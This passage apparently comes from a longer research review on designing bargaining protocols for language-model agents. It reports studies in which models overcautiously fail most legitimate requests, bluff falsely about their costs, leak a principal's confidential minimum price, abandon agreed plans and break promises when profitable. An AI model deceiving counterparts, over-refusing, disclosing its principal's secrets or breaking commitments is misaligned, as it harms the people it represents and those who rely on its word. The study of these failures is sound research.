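A stronger reply is that committing early helps only against agents that give way. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 commits to a price of 80, and the buyer considers 70 fair. The buyer can accept with a probability just under 75%, so that the seller gains slightly less on average than the 30 it would gain at 70. A seller that knows this has no reason to rush to commit. If sellers commit anyway, the buyer loses about a quarter of its deals. The policy also doesn't fully protect agents that disagree about what is fair.

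It is unclear whether commitment races have a complete solution. In April 2025 a post titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed one, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. DiGiovanni wants to limit the damage with *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever its original strategy was. These changes can make a clash less harmful without shifting bargaining power. But agents may already have made commitments that rule them out. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg, 2025) also shows that determining whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be computationally hard.

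The problem is easier on a trading platform, which controls when a commitment takes effect. The platform can hold all commitments for a minute, reveal them together and, if they clash, draw lots to decide which one stands, so responding faster gives no advantage. Without such a rule, some models could commit much sooner than others. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a deception game with no fixed turns, GPT-5.6 Terra typically responded in 2.4 seconds and got 13 turns per game, while Grok 4.6 took 8.7 seconds and got 4. But speed had no clear effect on results in that game. Without inside information, the fastest model entered a deadly room in 33% of games, the second fastest in 25% and the slowest in 39%.

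### Splitting an exchange into small steps

A prisoner's dilemma is less dangerous if the agents can divide the exchange. Suppose the good consists of ten equal data files, each costing the seller 4 and worth 10 to the buyer, at a price of 7. The seller sends one file, the buyer pays for it, and they continue unless one of them cheats. If the buyer doesn't pay for a file, the seller loses 4, instead of the 40 it would lose by sending all ten at once. If the buyer expects the exchange to be completed otherwise, cheating on the first file saves it 7 but forfeits 27, the gain of 3 on each of the nine remaining files.

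The exchange is vulnerable at the end because the buyer has no more files to lose after receiving the tenth, so it keeps the last payment of 7. A seller that foresees this won't send the tenth file, which leaves the buyer no reason to pay for the ninth, and so on back to the first. Under strict backward induction, the exchange never starts. Less far-sighted agents may start it, but from the eighth file on, a selfish buyer saves more by withholding payment than it could gain from the remaining files.

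For this reason, *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between models, stresses that rational players must not know when a repeated game ends. If the exchange of files has a 10% chance of ending after each payment, it lasts ten files on average. The buyer always expects future gains of 3 × 0.9/0.1 = 27, so it pays. It would stop paying only if the chance of ending rose above 30%.

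If the buyer pays before each file arrives, a cheating seller saves only 4, so cooperation holds as long as the chance of the exchange ending after each step is at most 43%. But the buyer then risks 7 at each step, whereas the seller risked only 4 by going first. If the seller goes first and the number of files is fixed, the last step can be protected by a deposit of slightly more than 7 that the buyer forfeits if it doesn't pay. Sending all the files in a single shipment would require a deposit of more than 70. Some goods, such as a car, can't be split into smaller shipments.

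Small steps help partly because an agent can respond to cheating quickly. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested the effect of response speed. Two copies of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choice every second, but each change took effect after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, dropped at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20.

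One agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign of patience and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery at long delays to fewer cycles of retaliation, so the recovery is not a reason to prefer slow protocols. They ran only ten trials per delay, and their prompts gave the agents unusually agreeable and anxious personalities.

### What models do when they know the end

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how a known end affects play in a repeated *security dilemma*. In each period, two agents chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, played 80 games under each set of conditions.

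| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown end | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown end, public messages | 42.5% |

Every game had a limit of ten periods, whether or not the agents knew it, so the third row shows the effect of telling them. In games between two agents, Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked when the agents didn't know when the game would end, but every game ended in an attack when they did. Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 were over in the first period. Some agents wrote out the backward induction in their private reasoning.

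These figures probably overstate the danger for commercial exchanges. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, so the agents, unlike those in the file exchange, couldn't calculate whether nine more peaceful periods were worth more than one successful attack.

Cooperation lasted much longer in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, by Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026). Copies of Gemini Pro played a *Cournot game*, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and a higher total lowers everyone's profit per unit. Two selfish firms would each produce 5 and earn 25 per round, while two cooperating firms would each produce 3.75 and earn 28.1. In one game, both agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round five. As the announced end approached, one agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and in the last round an agent made a fully selfish choice of 5.25.

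Yao and colleagues also had agents bid for shares of a resource. Selfish bids of 0.5 left each agent with 0.5, while bids of 0.1 would have left each with 0.9. The agents lowered their bids, but the researchers had explained in the prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone and had advised the agents to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. The result shows that the model can carry out a cooperative plan, but not that it would find one by itself.

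Older models also stopped cooperating as a known final round approached. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), groups of three agents decided ten times whether to put 10 into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally. Even at 2.9, an agent got back only 9.67 of its own 10, so it always gained by keeping the money. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, contributions began at roughly 40–60% and collapsed by the final rounds. The agents always knew the number of rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the deadline from a general decline in trust.

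When a group must reach a shared target, one late defection can make it fall short. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents had ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 units or risk losing their savings. If each agent contributes 2 units per round, the group reaches exactly 120, so a single agent that skips its last contribution leaves the group at 118. This sometimes happened when different models played together. Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk, which suggests they were following a fixed pattern more than responding to incentives.

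### Direct tests of move order

None of these four experiments can show whether taking turns would have helped, because the agents always moved simultaneously. Chupilkin varied the number of agents, whether they knew when the game would end, and whether they could send messages, while the others varied payoffs, prompts, risk or partners. Nishimoto and colleagues came closer by varying how soon an agent could respond, but neither agent was assigned to move first. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) compares first and second movers, and most models' win rates differed by less than five percentage points between the two positions. But it tested older models, in games where the aim was to beat the opponent.

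Direct comparisons of simultaneous and sequential moves seem to be very rare. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) makes one using the *dining philosophers*, a classic computing problem. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork, nobody can eat. The table shows how often the agents got stuck over 20 or 30 runs per condition, counting runs that timed out as stuck.

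| Agents | Simultaneous moves | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0% |

Taking turns solved the problem for three of the five models and helped a fourth. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better, because it kept waiting until time ran out. The result fits the theory for stag hunt and chicken, where visible moves help agents avoid incompatible choices. It provides little evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, because no agent here gains by cheating another.

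Talking before each move can work as well as taking turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that exchanged three rounds of messages before each simultaneous move never got stuck in 20 runs. With only one round, they got stuck 86.7% of the time, apparently because they had no chance to adjust their plans to one another's.

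## Deciding what a turn may contain and what agents may see

Messages helped the dining philosophers because no agent there could gain by cheating another. In a sale, an agent that can write freely can also persuade, bluff or reveal its reservation price. A designer can control this by limiting what an agent can send in its turn and by choosing what it knows about the other side.

### Four kinds of turn

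Suppose again that the seller in the running example can deliver early, which costs it 5 more and is worth 20 more to the buyer. The table shows a seller's turn in each of four forms.

| Form | Example turn | What it makes possible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 80 | Quick haggling over price | Nobody can bring up delivery |
| Structured offer with text | Price 80, late delivery, and a message: "We could deliver sooner for a bit more." | Explanation, persuasion, bluffing | The message may reveal a limit or contradict the offer |
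| Several offers | 80 with late delivery, or 85 with early delivery | Learning what the other side prefers from its choice | The offers reveal the seller's own costs |
| Discussion before offers | "Does the delivery date matter to you?" | Finding a better deal before anyone names a price | The other agent may exploit an honest answer |

If agents can only send a price, they miss the extra surplus of 15 from early delivery. Adding a field for the delivery date helps only if they negotiate it together with the price. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) points out that agents that settle each term separately can't trade one against another. When they negotiate delivery alone, the seller wants a late date, the buyer wants an early one, and neither can offer anything in return.

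When an agent can make several offers in one turn, the two sides can reach the better deal without either stating its values. The seller gains 40 from either offer in the third row, so it doesn't mind which one the buyer takes. The buyer gains 20 from late delivery at 80 and 35 from early delivery at 85, so it picks early delivery. The buyer can also guess from the two offers that early delivery costs the seller about 5.

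In *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains*, Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues (2016) use a protocol that allows up to k offers per turn. The other agent can accept one of them, leave, or reply with up to k offers of its own. In their example with k = 3, each agent sends three offers, then the first sends two more and the second accepts one of those. They argue that more offers per turn reveal more about preferences and make it more likely that one will suit the other side. This makes sense for deals with many terms but is pointless for a single price, because the buyer would always take the lowest.

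A discussion phase serves the same purpose but relies on honest answers. If a buyer says early delivery is worth 20 more to it, the seller may ask for a surcharge of 19. The buyer is safer saying only that it prefers early delivery, since any surcharge between 5 and 20 leaves both sides better off.

There is little direct evidence on whether a separate discussion phase helps. The closest comes from Erdogan and colleagues, whose agents could use a turn to ask a question without making an offer. Longer conversations helped most when agents knew only their own values, but the extra turns also allowed more offers, so the gain may not have come from the questions.

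### What words and numbers give away

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, illustrate the danger of free text with a used-car sale. The seller is asking 15,000 dollars, would accept 12,000, and tells her agent not to reveal her minimum or that she is keen to sell. The buyer asks the agent for her lowest price, and it names 12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of 11,500. The agent accepts and adds that the seller seems "pretty motivated".

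Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks of this kind, with a counterpart that pressed for private facts. Nine models mostly resisted the pressure while still doing what their principals asked, but as a group they leaked a private fact in 12% of conversations on the original tasks and 18% on a fresh set. Three others, including GPT-5, leaked in no more than 3% of conversations, but they failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% on the original tasks and 82% on the fresh ones. A low leak rate may therefore just mean that an agent refuses most requests.

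Removing text from turns doesn't keep an agent's limit secret, because the pattern of its offers also reveals it. For example, a buyer with a limit of 100 might open at 50 and raise its offer by 5 in each of ten rounds. A seller that knows there will be ten equal increases can calculate the limit from the first two offers.

In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) simulated 3,000 negotiations in which a buyer's offers rose towards its budget on a fixed schedule. Three prediction programs, trained on earlier negotiations, estimated the budget to within 5% of the possible range in 82–83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would have succeeded in about 10%. The programs were given each complete negotiation, including the final price, so the estimates would be most useful in a later negotiation with the same buyer. Language models probably raise their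 offers less regularly, but Rani didn't test any.

Adding random noise to the offers cut the programs' success to 33–40%, partly because they had learned from buyers whose offers had no noise. This protection also lowered the share of successful negotiations from 97.0% to 90.4% and made the talks about 1.4 times as long.

Text also lets agents bluff in ways that numerical offers don't, and these bluffs can backfire. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to GPT-5.1, which valued it at 26.6. GPT-5.1 offered 25. Claude replied that this was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. GPT-5.1 accepted the claim and raised its offer to 26, but Claude refused again for the same stated reason, and both ended with nothing.

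### Bargaining with and without text

Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment without messages. The same nine models negotiated the same supply contract 2,160 times, but could only make numerical offers and accept or reject them. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, efficiency before the cost of delay fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, and the talks took slightly longer. The weakest models accounted for most of the lost agreements. The strongest still agreed every time, and their efficiency fell only from 98.9% to 98.3%.

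The buyer's average share of the surplus hardly changed overall, but this average hides shifts in opposite directions.

| Model on both sides | Buyer's share with text | Buyer's share with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% |
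| All nine models | 53.5% | 54.8% |

Removing text helped buyers with OpenAI's two weaker models and sellers with Google's two stronger ones. The other five models, including all three from Alibaba, showed no detectable shift. In the running sale, the change for GPT-5-mini would lower the price from 74.9 to 69.2, while the change for Gemini 3 Flash would raise it from 69.2 to 72.5. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is the weakest of the four and could be due to chance, since Liang and Xu compared nine models.

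Liang and Xu conclude that GPT-5-mini sellers bargain better with messages than without them. But the experiment removed messages from both sides at once, so the difference may instead have come from GPT-5-mini buyers being too easy to persuade. A firm that runs a marketplace can't assume that banning messages favors neither buyers nor sellers, and would have to test the ban with the models its customers use.

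An earlier paper, *LLM Rationalis?*, found that allowing free text had almost no effect on price. Four small OpenAI models, all long superseded, negotiated the price of a house 100 times each, with free text and with numbers only. The median price differed by at most 500 dollars between the two formats, within a 10,000-dollar range acceptable to both sides. People settled at the midpoint of that range in both formats. GPT-4o-mini sold at the seller's minimum in both, although its buyers gained 24 percentage points without text in Liang and Xu's experiment.

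Some sellers played by these old models revealed their reservation price early in both formats, so removing text couldn't protect them. Text did let o4-mini make up an outside option, which it did in 7% of its free-text negotiations, compared with 3% for people. Background information mattered more than format for at least one model. In six follow-up scenarios with unequal bargaining positions, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was always 225,000 without details of the house and comparable sales, and between 230,000 and 233,800 with them.

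### Knowing what the other side wants

If agents don't discover each other's priorities through talk, a designer could disclose them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether agents benefit from having this information. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, negotiated a car sale with ten terms, such as price, colour, warranty and delivery. In some conditions, the prompt ranked the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible. A score of 0 means a deal no better than walking away, and 1 means an agent's ideal deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

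| Who saw the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's score fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. In their private reasoning, the informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the talks, so they had understood the information. They then moved their offers towards what the other side wanted without asking for much in return.

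The contracts show the same failure. When the buyer and seller wanted different options, such as different car models or interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers that conceded the model or interior were paid, on average, less than $1,000 more than sellers that got their choice. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much either agent cared about price.

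Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix this by requiring an agent to name, before each offer, one term it would concede and one it wanted in return. When both sides were informed, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient. The individual exchanges looked sensible, but the agents didn't build on each other's proposals. Stronger models may do better, although the next experiment suggests that some of them use such information so effectively that it causes problems.

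### Rankings or exact values

Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents trade two resources under three disclosure policies. Both agents could always see who owned what. With *least* information, each agent otherwise knew only its own values. With *coarse* information, it also knew which resource the other preferred, and with *full* information it knew the other's exact values. They had up to eight messages, and each model played 90 markets under each policy.

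The following market is built like theirs. Agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55. B values each unit of X at 95 and each unit of Y at 5.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives 2 X for 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 |
| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

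If A knows only that B prefers X to Y, it knows that B gains from an equal swap, and swapping all three units produces the highest total. It can't tell whether B would accept one X for three Y. If B valued X at 55 and Y at 45, B would lose 80 on that trade. Once A knows the exact values, it can see that B would gain 80. If B proposes the equal swap, A can counter with one X for three Y, which quadruples A's gain and reduces the total by a third. This is the kind of extractive counteroffer that Erdogan and colleagues counted.

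The table gives the share of the highest possible total that four of the ten models realised.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

When agents saw exact values instead of only rankings, the two models that had already found nearly the best trade did worse, while the two that had missed over a quarter of the gains improved. In markets where B had more scope to extract, exact values raised the average number of extractive counteroffers per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.63 to 1.13 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol's B agents captured 11.1 percentage points more of the possible total with exact values, but its A agents captured 22.5 points less.

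Extractive counteroffers don't always lower total gains. GPT-6 Luna made more of them with exact values but still achieved higher gains, because it also found better trades. A marketplace that only counted these counteroffers would therefore misjudge the policy for this model.

With ten resources, exact values helped nine of the ten models and made little difference to GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible gains. Rankings are enough in the two-resource markets because each agent's two values add up to 100. If A prefers Y and B prefers X, each values its preferred resource more than the other agent does, so they should swap as much as they can.

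That shortcut fails with ten resources. Knowing that B ranks a resource third doesn't show whether B values it more than A does, so moving it to B could raise or lower the total. In these markets, swapping everything that each agent held in abundance achieved only 43–72% of the possible gains. The agents also had at least 59,049 ways to swap the abundant units, compared with at most 49 when there were two resources.

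Complexity may not be the only reason for the reversal, because larger markets also offered different opportunities for extraction. The test used just six basic markets, each played twice with the resource names swapped. In price negotiations and double auctions, where there is no better package to find, exact values often made deals more lopsided or prevented them.

### Giving the information to a mediator

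Knowing the agents' exact values helps to find the best trade, but it also helps an agent take a larger share of the gains. A designer might therefore give the values to a third party with no reason to take a share. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models on 30 two-resource markets. A third copy of the agents' model acted as a mediator, with instructions to maximise total gains. It proposed a trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

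With exact values, the mediator came close to the highest possible total. When the same agents negotiated directly, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values. With rankings or less information, direct negotiation beat the mediator, because the agents could learn from each other's proposals while the mediator had only the information it was given. The mediator also had a different aim from the agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from moving the information to the mediator.

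A deal with a high total gain can still be unfair. In the market above, a mediator that maximised the total would propose three X for three Y, which gives A only a tenth of the gains. A would probably accept 30 over nothing, but its principal might refuse to use such a mediator again. A designer could instead have the mediator maximise the product of the two gains. It would then propose two X for three Y, where the product is 13,125, compared with 8,100 for the three-for-three swap and 9,600 for one X for three Y.

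The experiment also gave the mediator the true values. In a real marketplace, the agents would have to report them and could gain by lying. If A claimed that X was worth 80 to it instead of 45, the equal swap would appear to leave it 75 worse off. The mediator would propose two X for three Y, A's true gain would rise from 30 to 75, and the total would fall to 250. As Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies, a mediator doesn't remove the incentive to lie. A mediator works best when a platform can check the reported values against records such as invoices or stock records, or when one firm owns both agents.

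### Choosing the contents and the disclosure policy

Anything binding should go in structured fields, whatever else a turn contains. These fields still need clear definitions. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price per unit in the field for the total payment. With that mistake, an order for 80 units at 45 each would cost 45 instead of 3,600.

Structured terms also let software check a deal before it takes effect. In 13 of 270 price negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no deal. In 11 of these, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. The experiment's software blocked all 13, which would have been much harder if the price had appeared only in prose. The protocol should also state that the fields prevail if a message contradicts them.

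Text can supplement a structured offer, as in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, where agents send messages alongside structured actions. Whether to allow text depends mostly on what the agents are trading.

| Negotiation | Contents of a turn | What agents see about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a standard good | One number, no text | At most that a deal is possible |
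| A few terms, such as price and delivery | Up to three complete packages, little or no text | Which terms the other side cares about most |
| Many terms, with values a platform can check | A mediator's package, to accept or reject | Nothing, since exact values go only to the mediator |
| Many terms, with values nobody can check | Complete packages with text | Rankings at first, then exact values if tests show a benefit |
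| An unusual service or used item | Questions first, then structured offers with text | Facts about the item, but not reservation prices |

For a standard good, strong models lose little by exchanging offers without text, and the agent can't disclose its principal's limit in a message. But the buyer of a used car needs to ask about its condition, so the platform could allow questions about the item and block questions about the lowest acceptable price. A filter that looks only for numbers would miss a remark that the seller is keen to sell, so an agent shouldn't be given information about its principal's urgency unless the task requires it.

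A platform can start by disclosing only rankings and reveal exact values later if the agents fail to find a good package, but it can't take back a reservation price once the other agent has seen it. The platform should also retest its disclosure policy when customers change models, because in the two-resource markets exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 but hindered GPT-6 Sol.

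## Setting rules for revising offers, plans and agreements

A protocol can also let agents take back their offers and even their agreements. An agent may have good reason to do so if a cheaper supplier appears, a machine breaks down, or the agent finds that it miscalculated. The table lists four permissions a protocol can grant, using the sale between a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer with a value of 100 as the example.

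| Permission | Example | What it gains | What an agent can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw an open offer | The seller cancels its offer of 70 before the buyer answers | The seller can take a better offer | Making offers only to see how the other side reacts |
| Retreat from a concession | The seller asks 78, then 95 | An agent can correct a mistake | Demanding more when the other side has no time to counter |
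| Change plans after agreeing | The seller agrees to 70, then sells to someone else | The good can go to a buyer that values it more | Leaving the first buyer with nothing |
| Reopen a deal | Both agents replace 70 with 60 | Terms can follow new facts | Demanding a lower price once the seller has made the good |

### Withdrawing an open offer

An offer that the seller can't withdraw gives the buyer a free option to buy at that price. Suppose the seller must keep an offer of 70 open for a day, after which the market price is equally likely to be 90 or 50. At 90 the buyer accepts the offer, and at 50 it buys elsewhere. The buyer pays 60 on average, 10 less than without the offer, and the seller receives 10 less. To avoid this loss, the seller would have to ask 90, which would make the offer useless to the buyer, or charge 10 for keeping the offer open.

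If the seller can withdraw at any time, its software will cancel the offer the moment the market rises. The buyer then can't safely spend money on inspecting the good or booking transport before it accepts. Unrestricted withdrawal also lets an agent make an offer just to learn how the other side reacts. A seller could ask 60, see the buyer react eagerly, then withdraw the offer and ask 85.

A fixed expiry time is a simple compromise. The seller can't withdraw the offer before then, but it can choose a period so short that the market is unlikely to move much. A fixed expiry also prevents disputes over whether a withdrawal or an acceptance came first, which the agent with the faster connection would usually win. A counteroffer can end the offer sooner. In Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, each new proposal replaced the standing one, so a buyer that answered 70 with 65 could no longer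 accept 70.

*New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (Aknine, 2014) describes a protocol for travel bookings that becomes stricter in stages. At first, both the travel agency's software and its suppliers can back out freely. Once the agency accepts a proposal, the supplier states how long the proposal is valid and pays a penalty if it cancels. The agency can still leave without paying until that period ends, after which the supplier may quote a different price. This stage gives the agency the same free choice as the buyer in the example above, although Aknine wants the protocol to favour neither side. An airline whose fares change by the hour would need to keep the period short or charge for it.

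### Retreating from a concession

An agent retreats when it demands more than it did in its previous offer. GPT-5.1 often retreated at the end of Erdogan and colleagues' six-message negotiations. When it started the talks, its last possible offer came in the fifth message. The table shows how often it retreated in that offer.

| Opponent | Information | Negotiations with a last possible offer | Offers that demanded more |
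|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | Full | 17 of 30 | 13 of 17 (76.5%) |
| Its own copy | Coarse | 5 of 30 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Three other models | Full | 70 of 90 | 53 of 70 (75.7%) |
| Three other models | Coarse | 49 of 90 | 19 of 49 (38.8%) |

GPT-5.1 retreated about as often against other models as against a copy of itself. The 40% figure comes from only five offers, but the larger sample supports it. Erdogan and colleagues warn that what the agents knew also affected which negotiations were still open by the fifth message, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the deadline.

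Suppose the seller asks 85, comes down to 78, and then asks 95 in its final offer. The buyer would now take 78, but it can only accept 95 or leave with nothing. A ban on retreating from earlier concessions would stop the seller from asking more than 78 once it had offered that price. The monotonic concession protocol and Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations both have this ban. It ensures that a concession keeps its value and that the gap between the two sides' offers never widens.

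The ban is less effective against an agent that plans ahead. A seller that knows it will make the last offer can ask 95 throughout instead of coming down to 78. Erdogan and colleagues always let agents retreat from their concessions, so we can't tell from their results whether a ban would have made GPT-5.1 stand by its concessions or stop making them.

A ban also does harm when an agent learns that its earlier offer was a mistake. Suppose the seller offers 70 and then discovers that the good needs refrigerated transport, which raises its cost from 40 to 75. The sale would still create a surplus of 25, but the seller can't ask for more than 70 and has to walk away. The ban would also prevent an agent from correcting a mistake in filling out a form, such as entering a unit price as the total payment, as GPT-4o-mini did in Liang and Xu's experiment.

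When a deal has several terms, it can be hard to tell what counts as a retreat. Suppose again that early delivery costs the seller 5 more and is worth 20 more to the buyer. If the seller moves from late delivery at 78 to early delivery at 85, the price rises, but the seller's gain also rises from 38 to 40 and the buyer's from 22 to 35. A ban on raising the price would block this offer even though it helps both sides. A workable ban would apply only when an agent asks more for the same package.

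A platform could instead allow any retreat but give the other agent an extra turn to make its own offer. If the seller raises its offer from 78 to 95 at the end, the buyer then makes the last offer and in theory buys at 41. This makes bluffing expensive, but a seller whose cost has really risen to 75 loses nothing by retreating, because it would otherwise have to walk away.

### Changing plans after agreeing

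Agents can also agree on a plan and then do something else. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, measured how often this happens when two agents share a supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has private projects that need different mixes of these resources. Each can send up to five messages before they submit their purchases separately. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which are no longer leading models, played 720 games of four rounds each.

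Other language models read the transcripts and flagged *agreement abandonment*, the researchers' term for cases where an agent's final purchase clearly differed from its public commitment and the agent gave no public warning. It occurred in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of rounds in which the agents requested too much. The definition is broad, since an agent that said it was "leaning toward" one resource could count as committed. The automated labels matched human labels reasonably well on a sample of 40 rounds.

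Yao and colleagues found two recurring patterns when they read the transcripts themselves:

- **The agent forgot its own proposal.** One agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave the rest, and its partner accepted. When the time came to buy, the agent worked out its purchase from scratch and took all 10 wood. Its partner had taken 2, so both got nothing.
- **The agent dropped the plan for a better one.** Another agent proposed to take 6 stone and leave 4. After its partner had agreed and submitted its purchase, the agent noticed that 10 stone would earn it more. It announced the change and bought all 10, but its partner could no longer respond.

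The agents in these two cases lost everything along with their partners, so they probably weren't cheating strategically. In general, though, Yao and colleagues have not separated such lapses from deliberate defection.

Giving the agents more information barely reduced how often they abandoned agreements. In 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, both agents could see each other's projects from the start. They requested too much in 8.1% of rounds instead of 12.3%, but agreement abandonment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. Yao and colleagues suggest helping agents keep their commitments up to the final decision, but they haven't tested this. The simplest version would be software that copies the agreed quantities into each agent's purchase form and requires public notice before any change, while the partner can still respond.

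Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011) explain in *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* that a protocol can either make a forbidden move impossible or allow it and sanction agents that make it. Making the move impossible suits forgetful agents, but it also stops agents with a good reason to change their plans.

Neither approach helps with a promise that the agent could never have kept. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes such promises from feasible ones that an agent later breaks. For example, a seller's agent might promise to reserve stock when it has no access to the inventory system. A platform therefore has to check that an agent can do what it promises before recording the deal.

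When circumstances change, an agent needs instructions on what its new plan should preserve. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter!*, compare three aims: planning from scratch, changing as few steps as possible, and keeping the commitments that others rely on. In a simulated warehouse, a method that served one aim did poorly on the others. A supplier's agent that only minimises changes might keep nine steps out of ten but drop the one delivery its customer was waiting for. Its instructions should list the commitments to keep and the penalty for breaking each one.

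### What sanctions achieve

Some agents break agreements on purpose. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises when it pays them to. Researchers had already studied this problem with simpler agents. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once. The agents weren't language models, and they negotiated under one of two protocols:

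- Under *Mutual Proposal*, the only possible contract between two players is a one-turn peace, which takes effect if both propose it.
- Under *Propose-Choose*, each player can offer every other player a contract that fixes both players' next moves. Each then chooses one of the contracts it has proposed or received, and a contract takes effect if both its parties choose it.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.6 times as often under Mutual Proposal. When agents were free to break contracts, those that cheated did even better. The most effective simple cheat chose its best move on the assumption that its partner would keep the contract. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

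Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken a contract, which greatly reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others chose moves both to raise their own chance of winning and to lower the cheat's. When these punishing agents were in the majority, they won more often than the cheats.

The researchers then tuned a cheating agent to choose the best moment to break a contract when playing against six agents that punish cheating. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than they did. Under Mutual Proposal, it first broke a contract on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. By then the other agents had little power left to retaliate.

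Sanctions of this kind have two weaknesses. Punishing a cheat also hurts the punisher, so agents may stop doing it, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was not completely stable. Retaliation also requires further dealings with the cheat, so a seller that will never meet the buyer again can cheat without being punished unless the contract itself contains a penalty.

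### Paying to leave a deal

In a *leveled commitment contract*, each side may leave by paying the other a penalty they set in advance. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) shows how such contracts work between agents that maximise their average gain. An agent can leave without proving that anything has changed, and the contract doesn't have to list every event that would justify leaving. Mitsubishi has used these contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

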